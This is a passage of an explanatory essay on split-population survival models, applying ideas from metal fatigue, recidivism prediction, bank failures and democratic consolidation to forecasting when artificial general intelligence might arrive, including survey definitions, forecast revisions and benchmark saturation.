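With γ set to zero, the formula has no limit, and life merely becomes very long at low loads. Suppose specimens last 100,000 cycles at a load of 400 megapascals (a unit of stress) and one million at 300. The table extends both versions of the formula to lower loads, with the limit in the second version set at 200.

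| Load (megapascals) | Typical life without a limit | Typical life with a limit at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.1 million cycles | 0.1 million cycles |
| 300 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 250 | 4.3 million | 10 million |
| 220 | 12 million | 210 million |
| 190 | 39 million | Never breaks |

If the tests stop at ten million cycles, a typical specimen at 220 or 190 survives in both columns. Only the lives at 250 can help to distinguish the two columns, but the predictions there differ by a factor of two, and individual specimens often vary by more than that. Extending the tests at 190 to 100 million cycles would be far more informative, because nearly every specimen should break if there is no limit and none should if there is one.

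Later, in much longer tests, specimens broke after ten million cycles at loads that experimenters had thought safe. In 1999 Bathias claimed that metals have no fatigue limit, meaning that no load allows an infinite life.

The late failures are good evidence against the old limits, because shorter tests would have counted these units as never failing. They are weaker evidence that no metal has a fatigue limit. If a specimen breaks after a billion cycles at some load, any limit for that metal must be below that load, but the metal may still have one, and so may other metals. A defender of fatigue limits can keep lowering the proposed limit as longer tests come in, though each reduction makes it less useful for choosing a safe load. Tests cannot distinguish a load at which parts last a hundred billion cycles from one at which they last forever.

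## Separating who will fail from when

In a fatigue test, the load may affect both whether a part ever breaks and how many cycles it lasts. Similarly, a released prisoner's age or record may affect whether they ever return to prison, how soon they return, or both. A parole board deciding how long to supervise someone needs to know which. Schmidt and Witte therefore included each characteristic in two equations, one for the probability of ever returning and another for the timing.

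### The two equations

The first equation is a logit, which turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability between zero and one. If x stands for the characteristics of person i and a for their weights, the probability of ever returning is

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(a·x)).

The odds of never returning, (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, are then e^(a·x), so a positive weight makes a return less likely.

The second equation applies only to people who will eventually return. For them, the logarithm of the return time is normally distributed with a mean of b·x, where b is a second set of weights for the same characteristics. A characteristic that adds 0.69 to this mean doubles the typical time to return.

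The likelihood has the same form as before, except that each person now has their own p and G. Simpler models are special cases. If everyone has the same p, the characteristics can affect only the timing, and if everyone has the same timing distribution, the characteristics can affect only the probability.

### When a delay looks like prevention

Suppose the invented cohort of 1,000 people, half of whom will eventually return, is a comparison group for two programmes. One programme halves the hazard of those who will return, so the same number return but more slowly. The other halves the share who ever return without changing how quickly they do so.

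| Follow-up | Returns in comparison group | Returns with programme that delays | Returns with programme that prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39 | 20 | 19 |
| 1 year | 138 | 74 | 69 |
| 5 years | 400 | 276 | 200 |
| 10 years | 480 | 400 | 240 |
| 20 years | 499 | 480 | 250 |

After one year, both programmes seem to have cut returns by about half. The difference between 74 and 69 is smaller than ordinary chance variation. An evaluator who only counted returns would probably credit the first programme with preventing 64 returns, although almost all of those 64 people will return later.

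Return dates can in principle be used to separate prevention from delay, because delay makes the average return date later and prevention doesn't change it. But in a one-year study the delay moves the average by only about five days, with a standard error of about two weeks. After five years it moves the average by nearly four months, almost three times the standard error. A two-equation model therefore needs a long record even more than a one-equation model does.

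### What affected the North Carolina returns

Schmidt and Witte began with 15 characteristics and kept nine. The table converts their estimates from the two-equation lognormal model into percentages, each with the other eight characteristics held fixed. "No clear effect" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Characteristic | Odds of never returning | Typical time to return, among those who will |
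|---|---|---|
| 12 more months served | 17% lower | 13% shorter |
| Ten more years of age at release | 57% higher | 16% longer |
| One more earlier imprisonment | 11% lower | 6% shorter |
| Serious alcohol problem | 36% lower | 27% shorter |
| Not black | 91% higher | No clear effect |
| Use of hard drugs | 37% lower | No clear effect |
| Male | 59% lower | No clear effect |
| Felony, compared with misdemeanour | No clear effect | 99% longer |
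| Property offence | No clear effect | 43% shorter |

The felony result shows how delay can look like prevention in real data. When Schmidt and Witte let characteristics affect only the probability of never returning, a felony sentence multiplied the odds of never returning by 2.7. When they let it affect timing as well, the multiplier fell to 1.6 and was no longer significant, while a felony sentence doubled the typical time to return. Most of the apparent prevention was probably delay, though the 1.6 estimate is too imprecise to rule out some effect on the probability.

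These effects also depend on which other characteristics are in the model. For example, Linster and Patterson point out that the estimated effect of time served could change if the model also included age at release, because people who serve longer may be older when they leave. The same caution applies to the felony result, because the doubling compares people who served equal time, while people convicted of felonies generally serve longer.

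The data clearly support having two equations. Adding timing effects to a model with only probability effects raises the log-likelihood by 17, while adding nine useless parameters would raise it by about 4.5 on average. It is harder to tell which equation a given characteristic belongs in.

With an exponential timing distribution instead of the lognormal, age, earlier imprisonment and alcohol problems no longer had significant effects on timing. The other classifications did not change. Age and alcohol lost significance mostly because their effects were estimated less precisely. The estimated effect of age on timing was slightly larger under the exponential, and that of alcohol only slightly smaller.

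The estimates for earlier imprisonment changed much more. Under the lognormal, five more imprisonments reduce the odds of never returning by 44% and shorten the typical time to return by 28%. Under the exponential, they reduce the odds by 63% and barely change the timing. In both models, a longer prison record goes with more returns during follow-up, but the effect is split differently between the two equations. The lognormal fits much better, with a log-likelihood 16 higher, so its split is more credible. Schmidt and Witte considered the results reasonably robust, though they acknowledged that the two-equation model was more sensitive to the choice of distribution than the simpler ones.

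Their way of choosing the nine characteristics could also have hidden some effects. They dropped the other six, including marriage, schooling and supervision after release, because these were not significant in a proportional-hazards model. That model uses a person's characteristics to multiply their hazard by a single factor, without assuming a formula for how the hazard changes over time. If a characteristic makes returns less likely but quicker, the two effects could nearly cancel in this factor. The selection also varied somewhat between cohorts. According to Chung and colleagues, the model for the second cohort included marriage, which reduced returns, and left out felony.

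### Predicting individual returns

Schmidt and Witte wanted to know whether such models could support selective incapacitation, a policy of keeping people in prison longer if they seem likely to reoffend. Since 36.6% of the estimation sample had returned to prison, they predicted that the riskiest 36.6% of the validation sample would return.

| Prediction | People | Returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|---|
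| Return | 1,127 | 595 | 532 |
| No return | 1,951 | 540 | 1,411 |

Of the people predicted to return, 47.2% did not, which Schmidt and Witte call the false positive rate. Of those predicted not to return, 27.7% did, which they call the false negative rate. Picking the 1,127 people at random would have given rates of about 63% and 37%, so the model did better than chance. But only 65% of all its predictions were right, compared with 63% if it had predicted that nobody would return.

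These error rates come from the proportional-hazards model, which does not include a never share. Schmidt and Witte report that the lognormal models with a never share gave "more or less the same error rates". Adding the never share had greatly improved the fit to the cohort's return dates, but it did not help identify which individuals would return.

Schmidt and Witte nevertheless considered their predictions more accurate than earlier ones, such as those in Greenwood's 1982 study, which had a false positive rate of 56% and a false negative rate of 46%. This comparison is doubtful. If Greenwood defined these rates as they did, 44% of the people he predicted to fail did so, compared with 46% of those he predicted to succeed, which would be worse than guessing. His false negative rate was more likely the share of actual failures that his method missed. Schmidt and Witte missed 540 of 1,135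 failures, or 48%, which is no better than Greenwood's 46%.

They had more success at the extremes. The next table ranks the validation sample by predicted probability of return, using the model in which characteristics affect only that probability.

| Group by predicted risk | People | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 31 | 83.9% |
| Highest 5% | 154 | 70.1% |
| Highest 10% | 308 | 67.5% |
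| Highest 20% | 616 | 59.9% |
| Lowest 10% | 308 | 13.0% |
| Lowest 1% | 31 | 6.5% |

The 83.9% figure comes from 26 of 31 people, so the true rate for such a group could be from about 67% to 93%. Some of the other five may have returned after follow-up ended or gone to prison in another state. Even so, Schmidt and Witte thought an official would be reluctant to detain a group in which about one person in six would not have returned. They found it easier to identify people who would stay out, and noted that this is natural when fewer than half return. The model could therefore be more useful to a parole board choosing candidates for early release than to one deciding whom to detain.

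Linster and Patterson question the term "false positive" because it suggests that each person either is or is not a future recidivist, and that the model misclassified them. They assume instead that each person has their own probability of failing. On that view, if 31 people each have an 84% chance of returning, about five of them should stay out. Those five are not errors in the estimate, but detaining all 31 would still mean detaining them.

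A model usually performs worse on new people than on the data used to build it, which Linster and Patterson call shrinkage. Schmidt and Witte's validation sample came from the same cohort as the data used to build their model, so it guards against only the most obvious form of shrinkage. Chung and colleagues later reported that the predictions worked for a random sample but failed for young people, drug users and people with no earlier convictions. Chung and colleagues also judged the individual predictions too imprecise for practical use.

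They tried to fix this by searching for better ways to enter the characteristics in the model. For the first cohort, they tested nine age limits for "young" and 32 length limits for a "short" sentence, then tried 65 combinations of two characteristics. The best limits were an age of 20 and a sentence of 30 months in the first cohort, but 18 and 22 months in the second. In the second cohort's final model, race and sex mattered only for people who had never been in prison before. A search this wide is likely to pick up some accidents of the sample, and the limits probably changed between cohorts partly for that reason.

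### Ranking people and estimating their chances

Schmidt and Witte explain in a footnote why allowing for people who never return made so little difference to the error rates. The models gave people rather different probabilities of returning but ranked them in very similar order. The error rates depend only on that order once a researcher has decided to predict a return for the riskiest 36.6%.

Suppose one model gives Ann, Ben and Carl probabilities of 70%, 45% and 20% of ever returning to prison, while another gives them 95%, 80% and 55%. Both models rank Ann highest, so a prison that reserves its one treatment place for the person at highest risk would choose her under either. A board that releases anyone with less than a 50% chance of returning would release Ben and Carl under the first model and nobody under the second. In a group of 300 people, with 100 like each of the three, the first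 model forecasts 135 returns and the second 230.

A good ranking is therefore no evidence that the estimated never share is right. A few years of follow-up can show whether high-risk people return more often than low-risk people. It takes much longer to find out whether the share who eventually return is 0.45 or 0.71. Schmidt and Witte's split lognormal model gave both estimates for the same people, the first without the nine characteristics and the second with them.

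### Loans, banks and democracies

Schmidt and Witte suggested using the model for loans, because lenders care about both whether a borrower defaults and when. On an interest-free loan of $10,000 repayable in 60 equal instalments, a borrower who stops after six payments still owes $9,000, while one who stops after 50 owes about $1,700. A credit score based only on the probability of default would not distinguish between them. Loan records also have an advantage over prison records, because a borrower who has made the last payment can no longer default. A lender with records of completed loans can therefore count the borrowers who never defaulted instead of extrapolating.

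Banks have no such end date. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *Separating the likelihood and timing of bank failure*, applied the same division to banks, and *A Split-Population Duration Approach to Understanding Agricultural Banking Survival Strategies* used it to study agricultural and other banks in the recession of the late 2000s. A bank that survives one recession may fail in the next, so it seems safer to read the estimated share that never fails in such a study as the share that would survive that crisis.

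In political science, *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik, 2008) treats a democracy's return to authoritarian rule as the event. Some democracies last because they are consolidated and will never revert, while others last only because circumstances have been favourable. Svolik found that economic development, the type of executive and the type of earlier authoritarian regime affected whether a democracy consolidated, but not how soon an unconsolidated one collapsed. Only recessions were associated with the timing of collapse.

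Svolik also concluded that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk of early collapse and overestimated the risk of late collapse. Averaging fragile and consolidated democracies together would produce these errors. He judged that many existing democracies were consolidated, but each was a censored observation, like a released prisoner who has not yet reoffended.

Svolik returned to the question with new data in *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015). He also changed the model, so the study was not a holdout test of his 2008 estimates. Instead of dividing democracies into two groups, he looked for a point in a democracy's life when its risk of breakdown fell sharply and stayed low. The new data separated military coups from takeovers by leaders already in office, and he found that new democracies consolidate against coups but not against takeovers by incumbents. A democracy no longer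 at risk from its army can therefore still lose its freedom to an elected leader, so it is doubtful that the democracies he had earlier counted as consolidated belong in a group that will never fail.

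## What carries over to forecasts of when AI will arrive

Advanced AI will arrive once or not at all, so forecasters can't compare cases as Svolik did with democracies that had broken down and democracies that had lasted. Recidivism studies estimate the share who will never reoffend from data on thousands of people, including hundreds of dated returns, but an AI forecaster has a single case in which, by most accounts, the event has not happened.

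### One unit and no event

Forecasters usually call the event artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. If AGI has not arrived by time T, the whole likelihood is a single censored factor:

L = 1 − p · G(T).

Here p is the probability that AGI will ever arrive, and G(T) is the probability that it would have arrived by now if it is ever going to. The likelihood is highest when p · G(T) is zero, so the record fits equally well whether AGI is impossible (p = 0) or certain but still too early to expect (G(T) = 0). Because there are no dated events to distinguish these cases, p has to come from judgement.

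The absence of AGI so far is also weak evidence about whether it will ever arrive, so a forecaster's estimate still depends mostly on the probability they started with. If a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI will never arrive, and thinks there was a 30% chance it would have arrived by now if it was ever going to, the formula for a surviving unit raises the probability of never to 0.2/(1 − 0.8 × 0.3), or about 26%. If the chance of arrival by now was only 5%, the probability of never rises to about 21%.

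Researchers disagree even about whether AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists. There is also no agreed starting date from which to measure T, as there is when someone leaves prison.

### An 80% chance before 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they would expect this if it happens. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25%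 chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

Suppose one forecaster accepts all the experts' figures. The conditional median puts half of the 80% by 2050, so the probability of AGI by then is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If 2050 passes without AGI, 40 of the remaining 60 percentage points lie between 2050 and 2100, so the probability of arrival before 2100 becomes 67%.

| Year | Probability of AGI by then, as seen in 2026 | Probability of AGI before 2100 if it has not arrived by then |
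|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 80% |
| 2039 | 20% | 75% |
| 2050 | 40% | 67% |
| 2065 | 60% | 50% |

Twenty-four years without AGI should lower this forecaster's probability of arrival this century only from 80% to 67%, because the original forecast already allowed for a long wait.

The calculation is valid for one person but not for the panel, because medians across people do not multiply in this way. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100, with conditional median years of 2035, 2080 and 2050. The median probability is 80% and the median year is 2050, as in the survey. The second panelist gives a 40% chance of arrival by 2080, so must give less by 2050, perhaps 20%. The third gives 15% by 2050. The median probability of arrival by 2050 is then 20%, half the 40% obtained by multiplying the two medians.

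The other 20% in the survey is not a never share either, because it includes AGI that arrives in 2101 and AGI that most panelists refuse to recognize. Like a study of arrests, the question concerns what observers record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, so it is unclear whose agreement would count in 2065.

### What would count as arrival

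In recidivism studies, changing the event from rearrest to a new prison sentence roughly tripled the share of people with no event after five years. AI forecasts depend at least as much on how the event is defined. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098.

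It is hard to see why machines that do every task better and more cheaply should need another 56 years to be able to do every job. The researchers do not know why the gap is so large, but think definitions and wording contribute. In the 2023 edition, the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, which could explain part of the gap if respondents read the question that way.

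A forecast cannot be scored if the event it predicts is undefined. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes this complaint about the State of AI Report, an annual review whose 2026 edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report graded last year's ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong. If half of those were only partly right, the grade for an undefined prediction will probably be very easy to dispute.

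Even careful forecasters can define AGI inconsistently. The Forecasting Research Institute says in the main text of its article that AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes the event as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. The footnote's definition requires more skill and omits the cost limit.

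The best objection to a fixed definition is that it may describe the wrong thing. A system could have little effect despite meeting every criterion, or fail one and still have a large effect. Forecasting several events helps with this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) does so for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. One event is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI systems. Another is the arrival of AI that can automate all white-collar work.

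Keeping definitions separate also helps identify real disagreements. A forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 and a forecast of AGI in 2050 can both be right. But the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, while a forecaster who agreed with the panel's medians would give a 20% chance by 2039 to a capability that is no harder to achieve. Definitions cannot explain much of that difference, though some of it may come from new evidence between May and November 2026 or from the AI Futures assumption that nobody deliberately slows development.

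### Dates first, "never" afterwards

A researcher can check what share of prisoners return within 20 years, but not what share never return. For the same reason, AI forecasters should state probabilities by date before they discuss whether AGI will ever arrive. People can give and score such probabilities without a view on whether the event will ever happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050.

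A forecast that gives a date can still be conditional. The AI Impacts question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and the AI Futures forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. p then describes a world without the interruption, as it does when prisoners are censored at death. If a forecaster gives 50% by 2047 on that assumption, but sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent AGI until after 2047, the overall probability is 40%. Such assumptions exclude bans and catastrophes, which are among the more plausible reasons AGI might never arrive.

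A survey question can also exclude "never" by requiring respondents to name a year. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about whether AI will ever have subjective experiences, which is a different event from AGI. Asked directly, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that it never will, and the median member of the public gave 25%. But when respondents had to name the year by which the probability would reach 90%, the public's median was 2075.

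One person could not hold both of the public's median answers, because a 25% chance of never leaves at most 75% for all dates combined. This doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, since medians from different questions need not agree. The study suggests that respondents may have given earlier dates because they had no "never" option. The same caution applies to older AGI surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075, which leaves at most 10% for never and all later years combined.

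Researchers can even remove "never" from a survey's results after people have answered. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the 2023 researchers as saying that they combined the answers by fitting gamma distributions, which always reach 100% eventually. The combined result in Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A single gamma curve through those two points reaches about 90% by 2100. Another curve, with a 20% chance of never, fits the same points equally well and reaches about 78% by 2100.

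The share of survey respondents who say AGI will never arrive can differ from the probability they give to that outcome. In the Cybernews survey, four of the 103 respondents (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be achieved. If all 103 had thought there was a 20% chance that it was impossible, the count might well have been zero, since each would have chosen the more likely answer. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal found a related confusion in an earlier question to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute had asked what share of panelists would choose a scenario, and at first presented the answers as the scenario's probability. It later corrected its wording.

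A reasonable objection to putting dates first is that a list of dated probabilities doesn't show why a forecaster has doubts. The reason matters because someone who expects a permanent ban should prepare differently from someone who expects slow progress. Forecasters can fix this by adding the reason, with its own probability, after the dates.

### Never, or only slowly

In the marketing data, a never share added little once the model allowed for households that buy very slowly. It likewise adds little to the panel's AGI forecast once the forecast allows for very slow arrival. The table compares the panel's medians, again treated as one person's view, with a forecast in which AGI is certain to arrive eventually and has a constant hazard of 2.17% a year from 2026.

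| By | Panel medians, if the other 20% means never | Constant hazard, no chance of never |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 25% |
| 2050 | 40% | 41% |
| 2065 | 60% | 57% |
| 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| 2200 | 80% | 98% |

The two forecasts differ by at most about five percentage points until 2100. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive could have given nearly the same answers as the panel, and so could someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that it never will. The difference between the two forecasts hardly matters for any decision that depends on what happens this century.

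A forecaster can do without "never" without assuming a constant hazard, for example by combining a scenario in which current methods succeed within ten years with another in which progress takes several generations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) recommends preparing for a range of scenarios and revising their relative plausibility as evidence comes in. It describes a plateau before AGI as quite possible, by which it means not reaching AGI "for a while". That is a slow scenario, though a careless reader might count it as support for "never".

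The argument for keeping a separate probability that AGI never arrives is that some obstacles are permanent. There was a physical reason to divide Meeker's circuits into two groups, and a forecaster with an equally definite reason to think AGI impossible should state it and give it weight. General doubt about the pace of progress is better expressed as a slow scenario, because later evidence can count for or against that pace.

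### Refitting when nothing has happened yet

With each extra year of arrest records, researchers could refit the model to new events. AGI forecasters have no events yet, so they refit to measures of progress towards AGI. This requires a second model, which can also be wrong, to link those measures to AGI's arrival.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter. On 5 November, METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimated after 11 weeks inside Anthropic that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI alone. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

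They published a revision within a week. They kept only the runs of their model that matched the new estimate, which moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of the forecasters now expected the event in 2027, whereas the one with the shortest timelines had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

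It is good practice to publish the old forecast, the size of the miss and the possible reasons, and very few forecasters do. The new dates deserve less confidence. When the constant-rate model failed on the 2005 rearrest records, the sensible response was to change the shape of the curve. Selecting the rare runs that fit keeps the old model, and if its structure caused the miss, those runs may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

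Some of the new evidence was also thin. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were only now making updates they should have made months earlier.

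One objection to frequent refitting is that it mostly follows the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked forecasters with good records and found that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. It points out that forecasters who use evidence properly should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A run of revisions in one direction is therefore a warning, as it was with the estimated share of prisoners who would be rearrested. The AI Impacts dates show the same pattern, moving from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

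A group's forecast can also change because its members change, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* warns. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied, and the survey probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided part of this problem by asking the same 264 panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, a real but modest change.

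Forecasts of nearer events are the closest thing to a holdout test. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. In the panel's survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

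Those misses are a reason to expect earlier dates, if the causes of the error persist. They provide almost no evidence about p, because a forecaster can greatly underestimate progress over the next 18 months and still be right that some later obstacle will stop it.

### When one route is blocked

A circuit that is immune to one cause of failure can still fail from another. Similarly, a limit on today's AI methods would not prevent AGI by some other method. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* (2025) describes a study by 24 researchers that included a survey of 475 people. The study found weaknesses in current systems, such as poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. Readers could mistake these doubts about current methods for a prediction that AGI will never come.

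In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, but only 3.9% thought it impossible. Most of those who doubt the present route must therefore think that another exists. Their doubt affects when they expect AGI more than whether they expect it, because it is hard to predict when a breakthrough will come.

Suppose a forecaster gives current methods a 30% chance of ever producing AGI and other methods a 70% chance. If the two are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, much less than the 70% chance that current methods fail.

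The weakest assumption in this argument is that current methods and the alternatives fail independently. If current methods disappoint, investors may withdraw money that would have paid for research on the alternatives, and a worldwide ban would stop every route at once. With the strongest possible link, the probability that both fail rises to 30%, but no higher, because the alternatives have only a 30% chance of failing. A sceptic who wants to defend a large probability that AI never arrives therefore has to argue that every route is likely to fail, which is a much stronger claim than that language models are not enough.

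### Benchmark problems as a population

AI benchmarks do supply many units. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers test AI models, and each problem either has or has not been solved by a given date. The fraction that no model ever solves would be the never share. Epoch AI and OpenAI, whose results appear below, do not describe the problems this way, so the comparison is only an analogy, but it allows a check that AGI itself does not.

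FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, the best score on a corrected version was 97.6%. Anyone who had treated the unsolved 95% as the share that would never be solved would have been wrong about nearly all of the sound problems within 14 months.

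Errors in the problems could account for part of the original 95%. If 40% of the problems had been faulty and models could get no credit for them, the launch score on the sound problems would have been about 8% instead of 5%, so even that many errors would explain little of the later rise. The score was low mainly because the record had only just begun, so every unsolved problem was a censored unit with almost no follow-up.

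SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI audited the 138 that models often failed to solve, and in February 2026 reported that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, even a perfect programmer or AI would score only 84%. The remaining 16% would look unsolvable because of the flawed tests, even if the problems weren't too hard.

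OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the set. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, so some apparent solutions may have come from memory. Memorized answers reduce the share of problems that seems unsolvable, while flawed tests inflate it, much as missing arrest records inflate the estimated share of people who will never reoffend. The net effect on a score is hard to know without inspecting the individual problems.

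Even a sound benchmark is a poor fit for the ordinary likelihood, because its problems are not independent. Suppose the AI models available on the first day solve five of 100 problems, and no better model appears for six months. A split-population model fitted to those five early events and the long flat stretch after them would put the share of problems eventually solved at 5%. But the 95 unsolved problems amount to a single observation, that the existing AI models are not good enough, and the next release could solve 40 of them in a day. The flat stretch resembles the quiet weeks before Product R's sudden jump in sales.

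Benchmarks also differ from AGI in that the share of problems eventually solved is more likely to be near 100%. Designers choose problems with known answers so that they can mark them, which means somebody has already solved every sound problem. A forecaster who predicts AGI from how fast models solve these problems must still estimate how much of a professional's work consists of tasks that are harder to mark.
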